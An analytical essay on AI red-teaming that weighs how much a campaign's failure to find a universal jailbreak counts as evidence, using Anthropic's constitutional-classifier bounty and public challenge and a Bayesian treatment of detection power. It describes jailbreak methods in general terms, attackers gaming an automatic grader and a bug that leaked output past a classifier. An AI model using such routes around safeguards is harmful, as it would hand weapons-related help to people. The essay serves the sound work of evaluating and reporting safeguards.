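# Reporting Red-Team Effort: When Failure to Break an AI System Counts as Evidence

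## Red teaming, jailbreaks and campaigns that find nothing

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. The attackers, who may be people or programs, are called the red team. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the weakness is usually a way to get the model to help with something its developer has ruled out. A campaign is a single red-teaming exercise with a stated target, period, group of attackers and rule for what counts as success. Some campaigns find no weaknesses of the kind the red team was looking for, and how much weight that result deserves depends on details that published accounts do not always include.

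The term "red team" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army took up in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, date the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s. Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to act as attackers against classified systems. NIST, the US standards institute, still defines a red team in this way, as a "group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack"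 (quoted in *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks*, 2025).

AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" and use it more loosely. A network break-in succeeds if the attackers gain access they should not have, but with a language model someone must first decide what counts as breaking it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, and CSET (2025) reported that participants from universities, government and industry knew of no established best practices for the work. At DEF CON, a large hacker conference, most of the people who spoke with CSET (2024) used "AI red-teaming" to mean prompting a model until it misbehaves. Majumdar and colleagues object to this narrow usage. They see red teaming as questioning the assumptions behind a product, starting before anyone builds it, with the search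 for flaws in a finished model only a small part. This seems right as advice on how to build a product, but the narrow exercise is the one that produces claims like "experts attacked it and nobody got through", and those claims need to be weighed whatever the exercise is called.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is a technical measure that stops users from obtaining harmful help from a model. Developers can train the model to refuse, and they can also add a classifier, a model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, does both, and it trains its "constitutional classifiers" on examples generated from written rules about what to allow. Under the sample rules in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework, but not with making the chemicals that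 the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. In the original system, one classifier checks the user's input and another rescores the answer each time the model adds a word or piece of a word, so it can cut the answer off partway through.

A jailbreak is an input or prompting strategy that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks vary in how much they unlock. Suppose a library's chatbot is told never to reveal the ending of a novel, and a classifier is meant to block any answer that does. A reader who gets the chatbot to reveal the ending of one detective story has found a jailbreak, though perhaps a weak one, since it may fail on the next book. A reader who finds a single approach that gets the full ending of nearly every novel in the catalogue has found a universal jailbreak, which is one strategy that gets detailed answers to all or nearly all harmful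 questions in a domain. To judge whether the endings are complete, the library could compare them with answers from a copy of the chatbot that has neither the rule nor the classifier. Testers call such a copy an unguarded model and make the same comparison.

Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks than about stray ones, for reasons that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) give in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A person without scientific training who wants to carry out a dangerous process needs help at many separate steps, in more detail than a textbook would give, and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten leaves this novice stuck, and so does one that gets only vague answers to all ten. This argument is limited to novices, since an expert who lacks a single detail may need only one answer. A campaign can therefore end without a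 universal jailbreak and still have drawn harmful material out of the model, as Sharma and colleagues say theirs did.

### Experts, bounties and public challenges

Organisers find their attackers in three main ways. The first is to contract experts. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found that handpicked specialists generally worked with fewer restrictions on time or computing power than recruits from crowdworking sites, and sometimes received versions of the model without its safeguards. (Some of the red teams were themselves language models, with prompts or training to attack on their own.)

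A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for each qualifying weakness they report. Anthropic's standing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, run through HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside hackers, pays for universal jailbreaks that get past the constitutional classifiers. Some bounties restrict who can take part. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announces an invitation-only programme for the model Claude Opus 4, to which outsiders must apply.

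A public challenge is a time-limited contest, open to anyone, to break a named system. Anthropic held one from 3 to 10 February 2025, when it put a demonstration version of its classifiers online (The Decoder, 2025). At the 2024 DEF CON contest, according to CSET, the organisers counted as a flaw only behaviour that significantly violated the model's published description. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single bad output was not enough, and entrants had to show statistically that their input was likely to produce it. Judges spent the whole weekend reading the submissions by hand.

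When nobody succeeds, these arrangements leave different records of effort. An organiser who pays experts by the day knows roughly how long they worked. The organiser of a bounty knows who sent in a report, but has to work out from usage logs how long everyone else tried. In an open contest, a large headcount may include many people who typed only two or three messages.

### What a failed search is worth

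Every campaign needs a success criterion, a rule for deciding whether an attack counts as a break. A campaign produces a null result when no attack meets that criterion.

One successful attack that others can repeat is enough to prove that an AI system has a vulnerability, however long the attack took to find. A null result tells readers very little until they know how thoroughly the red team searched and under what conditions. CSET writes that red teaming "can prove that a weakness or vulnerability exists" but cannot guarantee that none does, and it recommends treating red-team results as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions.

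Suppose one report on a chatbot reads "ten people tried for an afternoon and nobody broke it", and another on the same chatbot reads "two hundred people tried for two months and nobody broke it". Most readers will trust the second far more, and they may be right to, but it doesn't include the number of hours worked. The total would be 64,000 hours if all two hundred people worked forty hours a week for eight weeks, but only 200 if each person signed up at some point in those weeks and tried for an hour. Both totals exceed the ten people's combined 40 or so hours, yet the afternoon might still be the better test. The ten might build safeguards like the chatbot's for a living, and might have had a full description of them and attacked the version that customers use. The two hundred might have been newcomers whose accounts the developer closed after a few suspicious messages. If either group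 had found a working universal jailbreak, that would have shown that the chatbot had a weakness, regardless of the hours worked.

A campaign can also find nothing in a category of harm because hardly anyone tested it. Feffer and colleagues point out that in some of the exercises they examined, crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, so harms that take more work to elicit may have gone completely untested. Someone reading the results by category would see few or no breaks in the difficult categories and might conclude that the model is strong there.

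How much a null result should change anyone's mind depends on the campaign's detection power, which is the probability that it would have found a break of the stated kind if one existed. The record of earlier tests also matters. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Anthropic has had both outcomes with one family of safeguards. Its bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks on a prototype, but the public challenge of February 2025 then produced one against another version.

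### Who relies on null results

Developers use red teaming to help decide whether to release a model. Many of the large ones have published safety frameworks that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to guide, notes that these frameworks commonly call for a further check once safeguards are in place, and that red teaming often informs it. In Google DeepMind's version, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a red team would stress-test the safeguards with advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks, since a determined attacker might put in much more effort than any test can. The paper says that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to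 relate this difficulty to overall risk.

Outside evaluators also publish null results. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. For two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. This is a good way to report a null result because it includes the limit of the search and leaves open whether a larger sum, such as $20,000, would have been enough.

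Governments have also wanted such results. President Biden's October 2023 executive order would have required developers of models that pose serious risks to share the results of all their red-team safety tests. The order is no longer in force, but *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) predicts that later attempts at regulation will bring red teaming back. Regulators may also see null results indirectly, as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers or regulators can use a safety case to decide whether to deploy the system or allow its deployment.

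*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how much a safety argument can depend on a red team's failures. In the example, a developer argues that its assistant, with safeguards on, keeps the expected amount of large-scale harm below some threshold. Specialists in the relevant threats first write a representative set of harmful requests. Members of a red team then try to get the assistant to fulfill them, and the developer plots how many requests each member has got through over time. Next, the developer adjusts these curves for safeguards it assesses separately, such as account bans, and extends them into a smooth trend. If nobody succeeds, each curve stays at zero for as long as that person worked, and anything the developer draws beyond that point is extrapolation. Four hundred hours of failure produce the same flat line as four hours, only longer, so the strength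 of the evidence depends on how long the red team worked.

Bengio and colleagues warn that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". They base this on earlier work in which bugs frequently escaped detection, particularly when red teams had limited access or resources. They add that a red team's findings can change significantly with who is on the team, what instructions its members receive, how many rounds of attack they get, and whether the model can use tools. They also note that some research has questioned whether red teaming gives reliable and reproducible results at all. A reader who does not know the conditions of a red-team exercise cannot tell whether it found nothing because the model was strong or because the search was weak.

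A report of a null result therefore has to cover:

- the system the red team attacked, down to the version and its safeguards, and the success criterion
- the effort the attackers spent, in hours, attempts, computing power and money
- the attackers' expertise, and how much they differed from one another
- what the attackers stood to gain from a break
- the access, tools and feedback they had

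## The two constitutional classifiers campaigns

Attackers spent similar amounts of time on Anthropic's bug bounty and its public challenge, but the two campaigns had opposite outcomes. The campaigns differed in almost every other respect, probably including the system under attack, so they were not two attempts at the same test.

### The bug bounty

Anthropic announced the bounty on 8 August 2024, and Axios covered it the same day in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*. In *Model safety bug bounty*, Anthropic offered participants early access to an unreleased safeguard. It invited 405 people and counts 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and encountered the classifiers at least three times.

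Participants attacked a prototype that combined the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an input classifier and an output classifier. Anthropic had built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants received ten questions in that area and had two months to find one strategy that would make the model answer all of them. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an unguarded model's answer.

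Participants sent in 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues set aside 28, most of them because they were not applicable or attacked the wrong subject, and analysed the other 85. None of the 85 answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. A stricter standard required as much detail as the unguarded model gives. Under that standard, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

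The questions varied widely in difficulty. More than thirty reports contained an acceptable answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. Since a strategy had to produce acceptable answers to all ten to count as universal, one or two hard questions may account for much of the null result.

One report did at first seem to have answered everything. Anthropic investigated and found a deployment mistake that let participants receive up to 128 further tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a universal jailbreak, because the fault lay in the surrounding software and not in the classifiers. That is fair if the aim is to test the classifiers. But an attacker would not care which part had failed, so the null result applies only to the classifiers, not to the whole system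 that participants used.

### What Anthropic concluded from the bounty

Sharma and colleagues take the bounty as evidence that their approach defends effectively against universal jailbreaks, but they don't claim the prototype was unbreakable. They expect further testing to reveal weaknesses, and they recommend using other defences alongside the classifiers.

They also think the partial successes were less serious than they look. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the automatic grader, either by rewording a question until it was close to harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to include points on the grader's list. On manual review, many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

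The paper roughly estimates how much harm the prototype might prevent. The authors consider a dangerous process with 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and assume that a novice using an unguarded model has a 95% chance of getting each step right. The bounty's best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they give an attacker facing the prototype a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer at each step. Otherwise the attacker gets a half-detailed answer, and the chance of getting that step right drops to 50%. This happens at about 20 of the 50 steps in a typical run. Because the chances of success at each step multiply, the chance of finishing falls by around five orders of magnitude.

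Sharma and colleagues rightly call this model illustrative. It treats the steps as independent and leaves out that a novice who fails at a step can often go back and ask again. It also assumes that no attacker can do better than the best bounty participant. They consider this assumption cautious, and for most attackers it may be. But an attacker with a universal jailbreak would get nearly as much help as from an unguarded model, and most of the estimated benefit would disappear. The estimate therefore doesn't show how safe the prototype was if the bounty's participants missed such a jailbreak.

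The authors list several limitations of the campaign itself:

- The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy.
- The participants represented only some of the people who might attack such a system.
- Payment began at half the unguarded model's detail, so participants might have found stronger attacks with more incentive to look for them.
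- The grader had trouble telling general knowledge from information that would help someone do harm.
- The campaign covered only a chatbot with questions fixed in advance.

The software developer Simon Willison raised a different objection on his weblog on 3 February 2025, the day Anthropic publicised the results. He was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because he thought a strategy that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's argument that novices need help at many steps and the paper's counts of partial successes both partly address this objection, but readers who see only the headline result won't know about those counts.

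### The public challenge

Anthropic opened the challenge on the same day. Each of its eight levels had a question about chemical weapons, and the aim was to pass all eight with one strategy. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported that day that a bug in the interface let some people advance without jailbreaking anything. Anthropic added cash prizes on 5 February. It left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could keep working on the same target.

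For five days nobody passed all eight levels. Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 9 February that someone had, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder. By the end of the challenge, four entrants had passed every level. In its post on the results, Anthropic credits one of them, a team of two, with a universal jailbreak. It calls another's jailbreak borderline, because that entrant had to adapt it substantially for some questions and supply parts of the answer to the last one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the other two each used several different jailbreaks.

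Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work, but these totals may be incomplete. A chart in the same post shows 339 people passing the first question, so the headcount may exclude everyone who failed it. Leike had already given the same figures for hours and messages on 9 February, with a day left. Either the last day added very little or the final totals don't fully include it, and the universal jailbreak may have come on that day.

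| | Bug bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Prototype classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarding the June 2024 version of that model | Classifier version not stated, guarding "a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet" |
| Domain | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Refusal rate on ordinary traffic | About 44% | Not stated; the later system in the paper added 0.38 percentage points |
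| Duration | Two months | One week, 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 (central estimate 4,720) | About 3,700 |
| Outcome | 113 reports, none answering all ten questions | Four entrants passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and one with a borderline case |

### Which classifiers the challenge used

For the later system in the table, described in the second half of the paper, Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and trained them only on rules about chemical weapons. The classifiers guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

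This may well be the system the public attacked. It covers the same subject, and Anthropic publicised it on the day the challenge opened, inviting readers to try a model "guarded using our new technique". But Anthropic doesn't identify the classifiers in its post, and HackerOne refers only to "a demo version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Neither account gives the score at which the classifiers blocked a message or the share of ordinary traffic they would have refused.

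The challenge may have used a different system. Sharma and colleagues also describe improved classifiers for the bounty's wider domain, which refused about 1.74% of traffic, and Anthropic thanks three outside groups for attacking "other prototype versions". The 0.38 points are therefore only a guess at how permissive the challenge's system was. The guess is reasonable, but much depends on it.

Later summaries make the two campaigns harder to tell apart. Willison called the challenge a "public continuation" of the bounty. In its 2026 article on the next generation of classifiers, Anthropic writes that it ran a bug bounty "in which one universal jailbreak was found". Someone who read only that article would think the bounty's participants had broken the system, though the original paper gives the impression that nobody had.

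### Why the results might differ

Perhaps the prototype had a universal jailbreak that the bounty's participants missed. If so, Anthropic was still correct to report that nobody had found one, but anyone who concluded that none existed was wrong. The nine reports with answers to more than six questions make this more plausible, because more work might have improved their methods.

Better evidence comes from a later bounty on the same family of safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a low-compute classifier screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Bounty participants sent about 569,000 queries and found no single jailbreak that got the model to answer all the target questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model. Expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal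 jailbreaks for the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools, so a bounty on these classifiers can miss a universal jailbreak that other people can find.

That still doesn't show that the 2024 bounty missed a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues also report four universal jailbreaks against a descendant of the original design, with separate input and output classifiers. Participants estimated that they needed an average of 27 hours each to find them. But Anthropic had set that system to let nearly everything through, and it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The 2024 prototype refused almost half of all traffic and may have been much harder to break.

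Another possible explanation is that the system in the challenge was weaker. A classifier gives each text a score and blocks those above a threshold. Raising the threshold wrongly blocks fewer conversations but lets more attacks through, unless the classifier gets better at telling the two apart. For the later system, Anthropic both reset the thresholds and improved the training, so the net effect on robustness is unclear. It also moved to a smaller model, although its own experiments found that larger classifiers are generally more robust.

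Sharma and colleagues believe that the improvements more than made up for any loss. They replayed a random tenth of the bounty prompts. An unguarded model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and the prototype to 0.5%. The improved classifiers for the wider domain did better still.

However, the bounty's participants had written those prompts against the prototype, and nobody had yet tried to adapt an attack to the new classifiers. The authors acknowledge that the results may therefore not be fully representative. Their other test didn't measure adaptation either. The chemical-weapons system stopped over 95% of about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, but the set of prompts was fixed, whereas participants in the challenge had a week to learn from blocked attempts and change their approach.

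The challenge's task may also have been easier, probably more because its subject was narrower than because it had eight questions instead of ten. A method that gets one chemistry question past the classifiers has a good chance of working on the next, and a wider set of questions is more likely to include one on which it fails. The number of questions would not matter much by itself. A strategy with an independent 90% chance on each question would pass all eight 43% of the time and all ten 35% of the time.

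Chance and different participants could also account for much of the difference between the two results. The challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak, in its last two days. If Anthropic had closed it after five days, it would have announced a second null result. If a campaign of this kind finds one universal jailbreak on average, and finds are independent, it would still find none about 37% of the time. Two identical campaigns against the same system could therefore easily have ended the way these two did.

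Anthropic selected the bounty's participants from applicants, while the challenge was open to anyone. Challenge participants could check their answers with an automatic grader as they worked, whereas bounty participants mostly had one resubmission per report. Anthropic says the grader made jailbreaks easier to find in the challenge than they would be for a real attacker. Challenge participants could also read the new paper, which describes in general terms the approaches that did best in the bounty.

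Of these explanations, a weaker system seems likely to matter most, because the prototype refused 44% of traffic while the later system added only a fraction of a percentage point to the refusal rate. This assumes that the challenge used something close to the later system in the paper. The other explanations remain possible. The prototype could have had a universal jailbreak that was harder to find than the one in the challenge, and a luckier or differently skilled group might have found it.

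### What would separate the explanations

Anthropic could settle part of the question by testing the challenge's winning strategy on the prototype with the bounty's ten questions. If it worked, the prototype had a universal jailbreak that 183 people missed. If it failed, we would learn less, because the winners fitted their strategy to the challenge's classifiers and might have come up with a different one for the prototype.

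Publishing the version, thresholds and refusal rate of the challenge's classifiers would show how much more permissive they were. It would also help to know how many people took part in both campaigns, and whether the winners were among them. The case that the challenge's system was weaker would be much stronger if the winning team had spent weeks on the prototype without breaking it. If they had never tried it, a difference in the crowd could still explain the results.

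The best test would randomly assign attackers to one of the two systems, use the same questions, prizes and grader for both, and repeat this enough times to average out luck. Cunningham and colleagues come closest. They put successive classifier systems through broadly the same procedure and count high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that get sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Participants found 0.0187 of these per thousand queries in the system with separate input and output classifiers and 0.0088 in the two-stage version. But the guarded model, the questions and the bounty structure also changed between the two, and the comparison did not include the 2024 prototype.

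## How far a failed search should change belief

When a developer reports that a red team found no break, it usually wants readers to conclude that real attackers would not find one either. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. If a break of the stated kind were within reach of a given adversary, this campaign would probably have found it.
2. The finder would have reported the break, and the organisers would have recognised it as one.
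3. Nobody reported one.
4. The system that the red team attacked is the one in use.

If all four hold, such a break is probably out of that adversary's reach. Because the conclusion is about a particular adversary, the same null result could support it for a student with a free weekend but not for a well-funded group with a year to work.

### Objections to the premises

The hardest claim to defend is that the campaign would have found a break if one existed. The chance of finding a break depends on how well hidden it is, and organisers cannot measure that for a break nobody has seen. They can plant a weakness and count how many attackers discover it, or look at how long earlier red teams took to break similar systems. Both methods help, but a planted weakness may be far easier to find than a real one. An adversary may also have more skill, time or access than the red team had.

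A search can also find a break but fail to record it. In Anthropic's public challenge, Sharma and colleagues found that the automatic grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% on the fourth question. They estimate that a rerun would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Most affected users ran the grader again, so the errors probably had little effect.

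An attacker who finds a jailbreak and doesn't report it is a more serious problem. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of a cabin in the snow. Normally, a lack of bear tracks is evidence that no bear has come by. But if a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is just as likely whether or not a bear has come, so it is no longer evidence either way. An attacker who would rather use or sell a jailbreak than report it is like this friend. One attacker's silence does little damage if many others in the campaign could have found the same jailbreak, but if only the best attacker could have found it, the null result may be worthless.

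Readers know only what the developer publishes, which may leave out successful breaks. Suppose a developer runs three campaigns against a breakable system, each with an even chance of finding nothing, and publishes only the null results. It has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one to publish. This worry has less force for Anthropic's results, because Anthropic published the break in its challenge as well as the null result of its bounty. A count of zero also depends on what the organiser excludes, as with the bounty report that Anthropic attributed to a deployment mistake.

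The bounty is weakest on the last premise. Its prototype was impractical to deploy, so even a perfect search would have taught us little about any system that customers used. Developers who do release the version they tested usually keep changing the model and the filters, and each change makes the old result less relevant.

### When an argument from ignorance is sound

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an argument from ignorance. Someone concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or that it is true because nobody has shown it to be false. Logic textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy, but the philosopher Douglas Walton argues in *Arguments from Ignorance* that people often use it properly in everyday life. He also discusses abuses of it, such as the Salem witch trials.

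*On Arguments from Ignorance* (Hinton, 2018) sets out Walton's basic scheme: if the claim were true, we would know it; we do not know it; therefore it is not true. The conclusion depends on whether we really would know. In one of Walton's examples, a thorough FBI investigation turns up no evidence against a suspect. The FBI can reasonably conclude that the suspect is innocent, because such an investigation would have found evidence of guilt. A single phone call to a neighbour would not justify the same conclusion. In the red-team argument, the premises about finding and reporting support the claim that we would know.

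The argument is strongest when the records are complete. In Walton's example, a train timetable does not list Hatfield among the stops, and a passenger can infer that the train does not stop there because timetables list every stop. Hinton objects that a complete list leaves no ignorance, so the inference is ordinary deduction. He seems right, and red teaming can never support that kind of deduction, because no red team can list and test every possible attack.

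But completeness comes in degrees. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, imagine a staff picnic whose organiser says Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, this is no reason to expect Smith. If everyone has replied, he is coming. In between, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies. Similarly, a null result should count for more when the red team has tried more of the plausible attacks.

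Walton also counts a firing-range rule as an argument from ignorance: if you do not know that a gun is unloaded, assume that it is loaded. Hinton separates this from the other cases because the shooter has learned nothing about the gun and is only being careful. The distinction matters for safeguards too, since a developer can believe, on good evidence, that nobody will find a universal jailbreak and still prepare for one because the consequences of being wrong are so bad.

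As Stephens points out, Walton's scheme has the form of a valid deduction: if P then Q, not Q, therefore not P. But a red team can claim only that its campaign would *probably* have found a break, which makes the argument invalid. Suppose that 99 out of 100 similar systems have a break, and that a campaign finds an existing break 90% of the time. If red teams attack all 100, they will miss about 10 of the 99 breaks and also find nothing in the one sound system. About 10 of the 11 null results will then come from systems that have a break. Anyone who concludes from a null result that a system has no break will usually be wrong, even when every premise is true.

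The missing ingredient is how likely a break was before the campaign started.

### Detection power and Bayes' rule

*A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) brings in this starting probability by treating the argument's strength as a matter of degree. It counts the textbook examples as weak but not unsound. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) extends the approach to other supposed fallacies and argues that the strength of such arguments depends on their content.

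One standard example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". Hahn and colleagues think this argument is weak because we doubt that our tests could detect ghosts and because we thought ghosts unlikely to begin with. The argument that a drug is safe because trials found no toxic effects can be much stronger, if a toxic drug would have shown its effects in those trials.

A campaign's detection power is the chance that it finds a break if one exists. It is the equivalent of a medical test's sensitivity, the chance that the test detects a condition that is present. For a published null result, detection power also has to include the chance that the finder reports the break and the organiser recognises it.

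Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a break exists after a null result. Call the probability before the campaign *h* and the detection power *d*. Organisers can check a reported break by repeating it, so assume that they never announce a false one. Then:

probability of a break after a null result = *h*(1 − *d*) / [*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)]

The numerator of the fraction is the probability that a break exists and the campaign misses it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that no break exists.

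If 50 of 100 systems have a break, the prior probability of a break is 50%. A campaign with a detection power of 0.9 finds 45 of the breaks and misses 5. It also finds nothing in the 50 sound systems, so 5 of its 55 null results, or about 9%, come from systems that have a break. A campaign with a detection power of 0.3 misses 35 breaks, which raises that share to 35 of 85, or about 41%. Either null result could be reported as "nobody broke it", but the first should remove most of a reader's worry and the second should barely reduce it.

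| Probability of a break before the campaign | After a null result, power 0.9 | After a null result, power 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 15% |
| 50% | 9% | 41% |
| 90% | 47% | 86% |
| 99% | 91% | 99% |

The AI Security Institute has an unbroken record of finding vulnerabilities, so someone asking whether a new system has any weakness at all should start with a high prior, near the bottom of the table. The prior for a universal jailbreak in one narrow domain can reasonably be lower, because that kind of break is much harder to achieve.

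Doubts about the other premises quickly weaken a strong result. If a campaign has a 90% chance of finding a break that exists, but only a 70% chance that the finder reports it, its detection power is 0.63. A failed search then lowers a 50% prior probability of a break to 27%, rather than the 9% it would reach if reporting were certain. If there is also a 20% chance that the system in use differs so much from the tested one that the result is irrelevant, the probability rises to about 32%.

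Repeating a weak campaign helps only if the new attackers try different things. Two independent campaigns with a power of 0.3 each would lower a 50% prior to 33%. If the second group only repeats what the first group tried, the figure stays at the 41% reached after the first campaign. If neither group tested a category of harm, the power for that category is zero and the prior should not change. Stephens makes the same point with the bear example, where someone who never looks at the snow learns nothing from seeing no tracks.

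People's intuitions roughly follow this pattern. Hahn and colleagues gave 73 staff and students at Cardiff University short dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Positive arguments scored slightly higher than negative ones, at 4.53 against 4.27. The reliability of the source mattered much more, with averages of 5.58 for good sources and 3.21 for poor ones. In an earlier experiment, Oaksford and Hahn found that people also responded to whether an argument rested on one test or fifty. So readers can adjust for the quality of a search, but they need to be told about it.

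### What 3,000 hours without a find can rule out

Detection power is hard to observe directly, but a simple model links it to hours of work. Suppose attackers find breaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, and what happens in one hour has no effect on the next. Divide a campaign of *T* hours into *T*/*s* very short slices, each of length *s*. The chance of a find in one slice is about *rs*, so the chance of no find in that slice is about 1 − *rs*. The chance that all the slices are empty is then about (1 − *rs*)^(*T*/*s*), which approaches *e*^(−*rT*) as the slices get shorter, where *e* is about 2.718.

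By the usual convention, a null result is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. That chance falls to 5% when *e*^(−*rT*) = 0.05, which gives *rT* = ln 20, very close to 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*T*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If a 3,000-hour campaign finds nothing, the upper bound on the true rate is one find per 1,000 hours. At any higher rate, such a campaign would find something at least 95% of the time. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the bound is less reassuring than "3,000 hours" may suggest. At one find per 1,000 hours, a person who worked for 100 hours would have nearly a 10% chance of a break, and ten such people working separately would have a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

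The bound also depends on an accurate count of hours. Sharma and colleagues estimated the bounty's hours from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Across that range, the upper bound runs from about one find per 1,100 hours to one per 2,500.

Anthropic's public challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. Suppose, for illustration, that this was the true rate for one system and one pool of attackers. A campaign of 3,000 hours would then produce 0.81 finds on average and would find nothing about 44% of the time (*e*^(−0.81)). Even a campaign of 4,720 hours, the central estimate for the bounty, would find nothing 28% of the time.

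This illustration shows that a null result on this scale would be unremarkable even if the same people could break the same system with somewhat more work. The figures do not describe what happened in the bounty, because the two campaigns had different attackers and probably different systems. The underlying rate is also very uncertain, since one find in 3,700 hours is compatible, at the 95% level, with anything from about one per 660 hours to one per 146,000.

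Under the constant-rate model, a campaign's detection power is 1 − *e*^(−*rT*), so it depends on how hard the break is to find. The following table applies this formula to a 3,000-hour campaign and a reader who starts with a 50% belief that a break exists.

| Average hours needed to find the break | Chance that the campaign finds it | Probability of such a break after a null result |
|---|---|---|
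| 500 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 5% |
| 3,700 | 56% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 43% |
| 30,000 | 10% | 48% |

If a campaign of this size fails, that is close to conclusive evidence against breaks that take a few hundred hours to find, but almost no evidence against breaks that take tens of thousands. A campaign's detection power therefore means little unless it is given for a specific level of difficulty.

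### Why attackers do not fit the model

The constant-rate model would suit a machine that tries random inputs without using the results of earlier attempts. People attacking a safeguard behave differently, and most of the differences make the 3/*T* bound too optimistic about what an adversary could do.

Someone who has spent a week watching a classifier block messages has a better idea of what to try next than someone who has just arrived, so an attacker's chance of finding a break tends to rise over time. Suppose a campaign had an 80% chance of finding nothing in its first month. If the rate of finding breaks stayed constant, a second month would have a 20% chance of producing one. If the rate started at zero and grew linearly, that chance would be 49%. An adversary who carries on where the red team stopped could therefore do much better than the red team's record would suggest.

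The public challenge looks a little like this, since all its successes came in the last two days. But the cash prizes Anthropic added partway through may also have contributed.

Learning also means that an attacker's hundredth hour is likely to be more productive than a newcomer's first. Attackers differ in skill too, so an average over all of them can hide a few who find breaks far faster than the rest.

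Red-teamers also share what they find. If ten people follow the same tip, their 100 hours may cover a narrower range of attacks than 100 hours of separate work, although they may also get further by building on each other's progress. If someone publishes a working jailbreak after the campaign, the next attacker can copy it in a few minutes, however long the average search took.

Finally, red teamers choose where to look, and they usually start with methods that have worked on other systems. Thousands of hours spent on variations of familiar methods may leave an unfamiliar one untested, and the campaign's power to detect a break that uses it is then close to zero. An adversary who reads the red team's published report can deliberately try methods it didn't cover. The independence assumption fails here as well, because a red team that overlooked an approach in its first 1,000 hours will probably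 overlook it in the next 1,000.

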